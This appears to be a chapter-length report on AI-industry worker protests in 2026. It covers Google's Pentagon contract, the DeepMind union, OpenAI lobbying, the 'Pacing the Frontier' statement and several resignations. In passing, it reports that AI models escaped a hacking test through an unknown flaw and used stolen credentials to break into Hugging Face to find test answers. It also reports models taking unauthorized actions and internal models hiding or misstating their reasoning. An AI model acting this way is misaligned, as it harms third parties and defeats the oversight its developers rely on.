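In late April, as the press reported that a deal was close, more than 560 Google employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. The number of signatories soon passed 600. In early May, an unnamed DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it had reached around a thousand, or 0.5 percent of the workforce. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that twenty directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, which is unusual for a staff protest.

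The signers asked for more than the February signers had. They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, arguing that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google could never know how the military was using its models there. The argument is reasonable, but the demand was much harder to grant, because a company can accept two exclusions and keep the customer, while refusing all classified work means it can no longer supply the military's classified systems. Turner signed although he thought this was the wrong place to draw the line.

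Google signed the contract anyway and never announced it internally. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. A staff memo said the company "proudly" worked with the US military but didn't mention the contract.

| | OpenAI's contract after March 2 | Google's contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted use | Any lawful use, with a ban on intentional domestic surveillance | Any lawful purpose |
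| Surveillance of Americans | "Shall not be intentionally used" | "Should not be used", with no enforceable duty |
| Safety filters | No published duty to change them | Google must adjust them if the government asks |
| How staff learned of it | Public announcement | Press reports |
| Outcome for protesters | Partial concession | No change |

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Nolan that Google's contract lacked even the guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to contain. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might weaken that guarantee.

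Google stopped bidding for a separate drone contract after an ethics review, according to Turner. Its reviewers could apparently still block a project with an obvious military purpose, but if a contract allows any lawful purpose, they may never learn what the technology is used for.

### Why Google's staff got less than OpenAI's

By late April OpenAI and xAI had signed, and on May 1 the Pentagon listed eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google could say that refusing would achieve nothing, since the military would use another company's model. That argument helps explain why Google signed, but not why it accepted weaker terms than OpenAI. Google's lawyers could have copied OpenAI's published clause. The Pentagon may have been less willing to bargain by then, as it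 had several suppliers to choose from.

Fear of reprisal could also explain Google's decision to sign. Google had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from its military customers for refusing. In a memo to senior colleagues, Turner predicted that Google would yield because of its many government contracts and its competition cases. In the cost model, the threat raised the concession cost far above the value of the contract. However, Microsoft filed its own brief supporting Anthropic, while Google filed none, so a large government supplier could take some risk. OpenAI also got its wording changed while dealing with the same government.

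Former and current employees told Nolan that layoffs had weakened their bargaining power. This is probably true of Google as a whole but less convincing for DeepMind, which hasn't had layoffs in years, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Fear for their jobs also didn't stop Google's staff from signing petitions. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) reported that by July more than 4,500 had signed one for protection against layoffs.

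That petition also suggests that closing message boards had not made large protests impossible. Thousands of Google employees could still reach one another when the subject was their own jobs. Turner collected 250 names in a day or two using one discussion channel and private messages. The closures may have mattered more for a cause that didn't affect most staff directly, because people had to hear about it before they could care. Employees also disagree less about layoffs than about military contracts, and US labour law is more likely to protect a protest about layoffs.

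Secrecy is a better-supported explanation. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that some colleagues didn't know about the letter, and many didn't know about the deal. OpenAI had made a public announcement, so everyone at the company learned the same thing at the same time. Google's employees had to piece the story together from the press, and nobody could be sure how many colleagues had read the coverage. But secrecy can't explain everything, because the February letter had already warned that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google, and the April signers wrote before the deal was final.

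Customers probably explain much of the remaining difference. There is no sign that Google lost users over its contract, and the deal received less public scrutiny than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's had come first. Without much press coverage or many cancellations, Google's protesters had to rely on their own power to disrupt the company, and 1,000 signatures did little to demonstrate that power. A comparison of only two companies can't rule out a simpler explanation, such as Google's executives wanting the contract more.

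Nobody knows whether a threat from Dean to leave would have changed the result. Turner infers that Dean never made one because the contract contained no binding limits, but Google could have ignored a threat or persuaded him to stay. Dean left in August, on the day Hassabis went from DeepMind's chief executive to its chairman, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout* (2026). Turner noted that no public information connected Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. If he did leave over the deal, he left more than three months too late to affect the contract.

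Turner could no longer work once Google had signed. He left on June 9, according to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. When he published his longer account, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security.

### The union at DeepMind

In early May, a week after the deal became public, two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Google to recognise them at DeepMind's London office. This would be the first time a frontier lab had recognised a union. News reports often mentioned a 98 percent vote in favour, but only members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind had taken part (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). People who have already joined a union can be expected to want it recognised, so the vote is almost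 no guide to the views of the roughly 1,000 staff the unions hoped to represent.

The unions wanted the US and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI. They also asked Google to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it had dropped in 2025, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The right to refuse would be the easiest for Google to grant, because it could assign the work to someone else.

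Organisers also talked of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini but presumably continue their other work. A few dozen people with the right skills could slow a model's release this way. But no research strike has been reported, and managers have little reason to fear one until somebody shows that enough people with those skills would join.

Google replied that no vote to unionise had taken place and that it valued "constructive dialogue". It declined to recognise the unions but held talks with them. In November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for compulsory recognition.

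That month Google also agreed to let Prospect, a different union, recruit at its UK offices, including DeepMind's King's Cross office. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law giving unions a right to enter workplaces. Giving recruiters access doesn't commit Google to bargaining with any union.

### The October resignations

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had supported the union, resigned from DeepMind in October. She had been working on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, which she came to describe as "building the nice face of the devil", according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. She objected to Google's contracts with both Israel and the Pentagon. She stopped work the day after news of the April deal, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026) in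 *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. A second researcher's departure became public that month, and the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to.

Her resignation couldn't delay the Pentagon's work, because she wasn't doing any of it. But she also made public DeepMind's employment contract, which banned researchers for life from criticising the company. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that by early November Google had removed the ban from new contracts and said it didn't apply the ban to former employees. Researchers wanted Google to change existing contracts too, and by December it was looking at ways to do so.

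Liguori got a partial concession from Google within weeks on the right to criticise the company, though she and hundreds of others had got nothing on the contracts they wanted to criticise. As with OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, a former employee had an embarrassing document and the company could give way without losing a customer.

### The ballot

The vote on recognition had still not taken place by December 1. It will cover about 1,200 people, and the union will win if more vote for it than against. Organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half the office would take part. If exactly 600 did, 301 votes, or about a quarter of the staff, would be enough to win.

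A secret ballot avoids several of the problems that kept the letters small. Employees don't need to see others go first, managers can't identify who voted yes, and people who don't vote don't count against the union. The organisers have also chosen not to have a public leader, an idea they took partly from Serbia's student protest movement, so Google has no obvious person to dismiss.

A union win would not settle the dispute over military work. DeepMind's managers argue that the union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, so it would still have to press them to discuss a right to refuse projects.

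Its members may be well placed to try. The employees Steinhorn interviewed said that DeepMind worried about losing researchers, and that new recruits could take so long to train that the models would change in the meantime. They also described managers as "timid" since Liguori's revelations. As union supporters, they had an interest in sounding strong, and they did not claim that a strike was close.

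One of them thought that AI workers in the United States cared less about contracts with war departments than about the danger AI might pose to humanity, but that this concern could be enough to start a union movement there too.

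## AI researchers on safety and regulation, May to December 2026

Researchers at American AI companies acted on that concern in 2026, though without a union, by challenging their employers' political activity and asking the US government to prepare for a slowdown. A few resigned or lost their jobs. Some of these researchers were far harder to replace than the typical signer of a letter about military contracts. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a hiring war the year before had pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also let their researchers argue about strategy publicly on X.

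### OpenAI's president and the super PAC

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate with them. It has backed candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm a16z, gave $25 million each. In 2025 the super PAC and its sister group, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. Leading the Future also spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety.

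In the spring of 2026, OpenAI employees complained to the company's global affairs team about its links to Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, who ran the team, had advised on setting up the group. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane to clarify the relationship during a tense meeting in May.

On June 1 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post for employees, according to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. In the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and added in bold that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the post. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that employees could now show it to congressional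 staff.

On the scale of outcomes this was a statement only, and it was incomplete because it left out Lehane's part in creating the group. It was also hard to reconcile with what Nathan Leamer, who ran Build American AI, had told Transformer in May. He had described OpenAI as one of four entities funding his work and said that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had ever paid for any of it. Leamer may have thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, and staff wanted the company to clear up that confusion.

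Some employees also donated to a rival political group. By September 30 Brockman had dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Lovely, who obtained internal Slack messages, credits the employees for this in his headline. Curi notes only that some researchers had openly criticised Leading the Future.

Brockman had other reasons to stop. The midterm elections were five weeks away, which left little time to spend a large gift. OpenAI had also begun to support state laws of a kind that a16z opposed, so he risked paying for campaigns against his own company's position. He lost nothing by stopping, since he kept the second $25 million and OpenAI lost no customer or product. The pressure probably did influence him, but it didn't have to be very strong, and it came too late to affect his first $25 million.

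### OpenAI's change of mind on state laws

Earlier in the year OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees said they were disappointed, and within weeks the company had stopped supporting that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, which requires AI companies to be more open about safety. It later gave last-minute support to a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

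An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, welcoming the internal debate but saying that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". The two accounts can both be true, because researchers are the first to see the technology.

Neither account explains why other groups also came to support regulation. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it had passed, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. Neither group had a staff of AI researchers who might leave. They may have been following OpenAI or made the same political calculation. People close to the AI companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

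OpenAI's record on audits also looks more like tactics than conviction. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September Bores accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If researchers had persuaded OpenAI that audits were necessary, it would probably have supported them everywhere, although the bills may have differed in ways that mattered to it.

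The best evidence of the researchers' influence comes from people with no reason to flatter them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. Someone close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. The researchers could affect OpenAI's lobbying without lobbying themselves because the company depended on them to build its models.

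### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems during a test of the models' hacking skills. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two models escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown security flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of the test answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

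On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

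The signers asked only for the means to slow down later, though some news reports treated this as a call to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

The break-in probably does more to explain why so many people signed the statement that week than why the statement existed. The statement never mentions the break-in and is about automated research, which had worried people for longer. On June 4, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

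### Who signed

A copy of the list from late on July 28, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The signatories include 533 Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, as Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development*. The number of OpenAI signatories eventually grew to 394, about four times the 93 who had signed February's letter on military AI by the end of February.

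The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared each company's signature count that evening with its number of employees on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% |

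The Google figure overstates how many DeepMind employees signed, because some of the 199 signers worked elsewhere in Google. The 199 made up about 0.1 percent of all Google staff. Even at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, only one in ten employees did.

Few of these signatures can have been a response to the published total. The AI Daily Brief reports that people spent the morning talking about a petition circulating among staff, and that the statement appeared that afternoon with over 1,100 names. More than four-fifths of those who had signed by August 2 therefore did so before the statement was public. Because the organisers collected names privately, the public never saw the letter with only a dozen signatures, when it would have looked like a failure. But this also means outsiders cannot tell whether the signatures spread through a cascade or most of these people would have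 signed anyway.

### A protest that managers joined

The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief AI scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The next day Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, Axios reported.

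This protest asked the government to act, and any slowdown that followed would bind competitors as well, so conceding to it required the companies to give up almost nothing. Protests normally ask the employer to give something up, which makes this one hard to call dissent. OpenAI committed itself to very little in its endorsement, saying only that AI development might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it.

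Some signers did disagree with their employers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that an "indefinite ban on AI development" might soon be necessary. Neither company had said anything like that. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers stayed anonymous, although their bosses were on the same list. Perhaps they signed before they knew the companies would approve, or just disliked publicity. In February, when the subject was military contracts, about half of the signers had stayed anonymous.

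The mild wording let all these people sign the same text. Mowshowitz pointed out that it separates preparing to slow down from doing so, uses "pacing" where earlier letters used "pause", and avoids spelling out the worst dangers. Someone unsure about all of those questions could still agree that the option to slow down was worth having, so each signature revealed less about what the signer believed.

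Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained of "softpedaling". He said "emerging risks" could mean current models breaking out of tests or future models wiping out humanity, and suspected that signers and readers would understand it differently. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible but thought that was the right choice. The ambiguity surely helped to get signatures, but a government that wanted to know how frightened the researchers were had to read the 70 or so personal comments.

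### What the signatures changed

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". That common knowledge was probably the statement's clearest result. Executives had talked about slowing down before, but a researcher at Google couldn't be sure how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic agreed. The list of signatories now included senior people from rival companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he was glad to see "consensus across labs".

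As with the February letter on military AI, this helps only if each company would hold back if the others did. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on, no matter what its rivals do. Mowshowitz found hardly any sign of one competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, on the list. The signers didn't speak for Chinese companies either.

The government's response was limited. In September Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. That month the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also signed an accord with AI developers that encouraged them to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Both steps could help with a future slowdown, but neither provides a way to carry one out, and there is no evidence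 that the statement led to them.

Some people in the industry credited it with a more immediate effect. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some model work, and Anthropic revealed on September 1 that it had done the same. In a comment Nolan quotes, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?"

The incidents are a better explanation. In the week of the statement, Altman was already saying that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. By August the company had another reason for caution, because it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and followed incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The paused work included the riskier kinds of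 reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

The threat of resignations may have mattered more than the statement. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, though he was judging from outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures, including the heads of ethics and of safety systems, but doesn't give the reasons for them.

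### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he didn't want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives".

Several colleagues supported Coxon in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

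A resignation usually removes a critic, but Coxon's also prompted people who stayed to say what they thought, and in this way Hirschman's exit and voice worked together. Anthropic's leaders had said similar things about the danger for years, so employees risked less by agreeing with Coxon about it than by agreeing that the company was irresponsible. Hubinger agreed about the danger but did not call the company irresponsible.

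About four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay calling for AI development to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Coxon's resignation probably did not cause this, because Anthropic had written on September 1, before he left, that it would say more about pacing "in the coming weeks". Coxon also made no specific demand when he left, so the essay cannot be compared with one.

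Coxon had signed "Pacing the Frontier", as had Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October over military contracts, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed the same month. Three of more than a thousand signatories are too few to prove much, but they show that a statement safe enough for a chief executive to sign also attracted people willing to risk their jobs.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

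On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang, three members of its safety staff. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

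Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. He wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. OpenAI gave Forlini a different account, which did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

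Wang's case was about her access to an executive's email account, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She said that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but that this didn't happen. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she once opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning and spot misbehaviour. The letter says that he coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.

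They addressed the letter, published on October 8, to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking information about Astra to the press and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, avoid making models harder to monitor, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which staff had posted in 2023 to get Altman back.

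Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more confidential information or inviting a lawsuit, and the three have an interest in describing their conduct as normal. Still, the company's explanation is general enough to fit almost any dismissal. Google also cited its information rules when it dismissed activists in 2019 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021. Safety researchers are especially exposed to such rules because their work often involves discussing a company's problems with people outside it.

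The vagueness may deter people more than a clear accusation would. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed someone for selling secrets, other employees could have relaxed. The three wrote that their former colleagues were "left guessing where the line is", and a cautious person will avoid anything that might cross it. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". Employees' thresholds for taking part in protests would then rise, even if OpenAI never meant to punish dissent.

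Legal protection is also uncertain, because California's whistleblower law doesn't clearly cover conversations with an outside evaluator. In the letter, the three said they had been doing their jobs, and none presented themselves as whistleblowers.

No revolt on the scale of 2023 followed. In 2023 the staff wanted their chief executive back, most senior managers agreed, and Microsoft was offering everyone a job. In October 2026 the managers had made the decision themselves, and few employees had any way to judge the accusations.

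### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it. Some staff thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

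Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story but a tiny part of two companies with some 16,000 employees. Some of them may not have been employees, since Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates. Nobody published a list or a demand, so there is no way to tell whether "many" means a tenth of the researchers or most of them. An anonymous survey would be far more informative. The sources' anonymity is understandable, because the dismissals at OpenAI were less than two months old and the people most likely to know about unreleased models are also the easiest to identify.

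The employees didn't agree on a remedy, which would make a joint letter hard to write. One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but the companies would still use the models for their own research, which is where "Pacing the Frontier" had located the danger. Anthropic similarly replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

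No open letter or walkout over the unreleased models had become public by early December.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said the company would wait longer if necessary, and would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

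This pause looks like what the worried employees wanted. Mills's article, published six days earlier, can't have caused it, because Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned the pretraining delay in replying to her. Amodei also ruled out a security incident as the cause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The summer pause had followed incidents that Anthropic acknowledged, and Roon had hoped in September that the next one would be proactive.

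There is no public evidence that staff demanded the delay. They may have argued for it in private, but at Anthropic that would be hard to tell from ordinary management. Amodei had signed the same statement as more than 500 of his employees, and if he and his researchers had reached the same conclusion, neither needed to pressure the other. Internal messages from October or early November would show who first proposed the delay and who objected.

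Staff can also influence companies through recruitment. Amodei wrote that many people had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claimed that those companies then become more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He has a reason to believe this, since it supports his case for building advanced AI to make it safer. But it agrees with what the OpenAI investor said about keeping top researchers. If he is right, researchers can affect a company's decisions without signing a letter.

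The delay also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors might be expected to want speed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued.

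Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, an employee would blow the whistle. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's training schedule, so for now they depend on its employees to say if the delay isn't real.

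## What comparisons across protests can show

In most of these disputes, nobody can say whether the company would have acted without the protest. Comparing many protests might help by showing what the successful ones had in common. Researchers have been collecting cases since about 2020, but their records are much better evidence of how tech workers protest than of whether the protests work.

### Counting protests

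The largest collection is the Collective Action in Tech archive. Boag and colleagues explain that its founders searched a news database for articles about the computing industry in which a word such as "employee" or "contractor" appeared within 25 words of one such as "petition" or "strike". Members of the public contributed about 5 percent of the entries. The archive covers gig and warehouse workers as well as programmers, but has 1.7 white-collar entries for every blue-collar one.

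Boag and colleagues took the 150 actions from 139 entries tagged "ethics", some of which described more than one action. They sorted the actions using the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of 198 nonviolent methods. Besides the letters and strikes, they counted 13 assemblies and nine unions or other new institutions. Sharp's categories describe what protesters did, so they can't show how often protesters won.

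The archive now holds 506 actions from 1969 to 2022, so it includes the Project Maven protests but not OpenAI's staff letter of 2023 or anything from 2026. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022) lists it as "put to rest", though the group behind it is still active.

The causes of protest changed over time. Emily Mazo, who helps maintain the archive, says in Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that workers mostly organised around external issues from about 2014 to 2019. Tech workers formed twelve unions in 2021, then a record, according to Anway.

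Abdalla's newer collection covers only Google and Microsoft but includes actions people took alone, such as resigning or suing. Its 153 actions come from a search that returned 11,859 newspaper articles about the two companies' employees. Of these actions, 33 were anonymous leaks, 33 were quiet internal protests such as petitions, and 25 were lawsuits. Lawsuits and leaks were the most common before 2015, and petitions became common only later.

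The two collections suggest different trends. The archive still had nearly 70 actions in 2021, while Abdalla's count peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Both could be right, since the unions of 2021 were mostly at other companies. But newspapers may also have lost interest in protests at Google and Microsoft, and Abdalla had no way to correct for that.

Much of this research also comes from the same few people. Collective Action in Tech names JS Tan, Clarissa Redwine, Cella Sum and Mazo among the archive's maintainers, and between them they contributed to *Unlikely Organizers*, *The Future of Tech Labor* and the Jacobin account of the movement's decline. Abdalla works separately but also wants the protests to succeed. This is a reason to be careful with their judgements about what worked, though it doesn't make their counts wrong.

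Tan and Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya, who created the archive with others, also used it to study "AI workers", meaning anyone employed or contracted by an institution that produces or uses AI. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) summarises their work as an examination of how workers claim a role in governing the ethics of AI. That is a separate question from whether companies gave workers such a role.

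Boag and colleagues did look at success, but all three of their case studies are campaigns they considered successful. One is the Never Again pledge of December 2016, in which 2,843 tech workers promised not to build databases that would identify people by religion or national origin. Before the pledge, Twitter was the only large technology company that had publicly rejected a Muslim registry. Nine others did so afterward. The Trump administration never pursued the registry, but it may have had other reasons. Nobody had offered the companies this work, so their concession cost in refusing it was close to zero.

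Boag and colleagues take from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey the rule that "high concession costs require high power", which is close to the cost model. Three successful campaigns aren't enough to test the rule, because a researcher would also need campaigns that had the same advantages but lost.

### What engineers do on their own

Most ethical objections at work never become a protest. Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them about their past concerns. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only three mentioned software putting people out of work. The researchers recruited through social media, programming forums and a meetup, so people with a concern to report were more likely to answer, and the figures don't show how common any concern is.

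The interviews are more useful for showing how the scope of an objection affected its outcome. An engineer who reported an error in a crane-safety simulation got a full investigation. Another engineer, at a payday lender, objected to the whole business but saw no point in saying so, because that would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

Some engineers got their way without protesting openly. A researcher who didn't want to build software that identifies faces persuaded managers to settle for software that checks whether two photos show the same person. He argued that the team was too short-staffed for the harder task. Another engineer, asked to get round spam filters, deliberately did the job badly.

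Resigning had mixed results. One contractor's employer hired somebody else. Another interviewee had been the only competent developer on a project and believed it couldn't have continued, and a third heard that the client had cancelled. These are people's own accounts of their importance, but they fit the idea of the pivotal worker. Only one of the 21 interviewees brought up unionising, and he said of his attempt, "I was doing that alone".

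Larger surveys suggest that silent discomfort is common. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most said they would turn a blind eye if put in a compromising position. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, confirmed earlier findings that a company's culture matters a great deal. Neither result shows how many respondents would sign a letter if enough colleagues did.

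### When the AI is aimed at the staff

One might expect workers to protest more readily about AI that management imposes on them than about a distant customer's use of it. Two recent letters allow a comparison, although both also contain objections to customers' uses.

In November 2025 Amazon employees published an open letter about the company's "warp-speed" development of AI. Its demands, set out in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Let’s Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth*, included:

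- running every data centre on new, local renewable energy, and ending custom AI for oil and gas companies
- giving groups of non-managers a large say in whether their departments use AI and how AI-related layoffs happen
- no AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation

The organisers had been collecting signatures since October, according to HR Grapevine's *'Staggering damage'* (2025), and listed signers by job title only. *'Warp-Speed AI Approach Will Do Staggering Damage To Jobs & Earth'* (Kanchwala, 2025) reported 1,039 signatures by December 1, equal to 0.07 percent of Amazon's 1.53 million staff. Not all the signers were among the company's 350,000 corporate employees, but even if they had been, they would have made up only 0.3 percent of that group.

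Amazon called the claim that it had abandoned its climate goals "categorically false", according to *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI* (Paoli, 2025). Asked about job cuts, a spokesperson pointed to an earlier memo about the need to move fast, and Amazon offered the signers nothing.

The Microsoft letter of November 2026 resembles Amazon's. Its signers demand no AI without worker input and protections for workers and communities, and they want Microsoft not to trade away its environmental promises. According to Kanchwala, they also want the company to stop rewarding and reprimanding employees based on their use of AI tools. WinFuture's *Microsoft-Mitarbeiter rebellieren* (2026) adds that they want Microsoft to end its work with the US immigration police and the Israeli military. The buyouts gave the letter publicity but didn't cause it, since it was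 already circulating when Microsoft announced them.

No signature count or reply from the company had become public by early December. *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Nadella was still complaining that some teams hadn't "got the memo" on AI.

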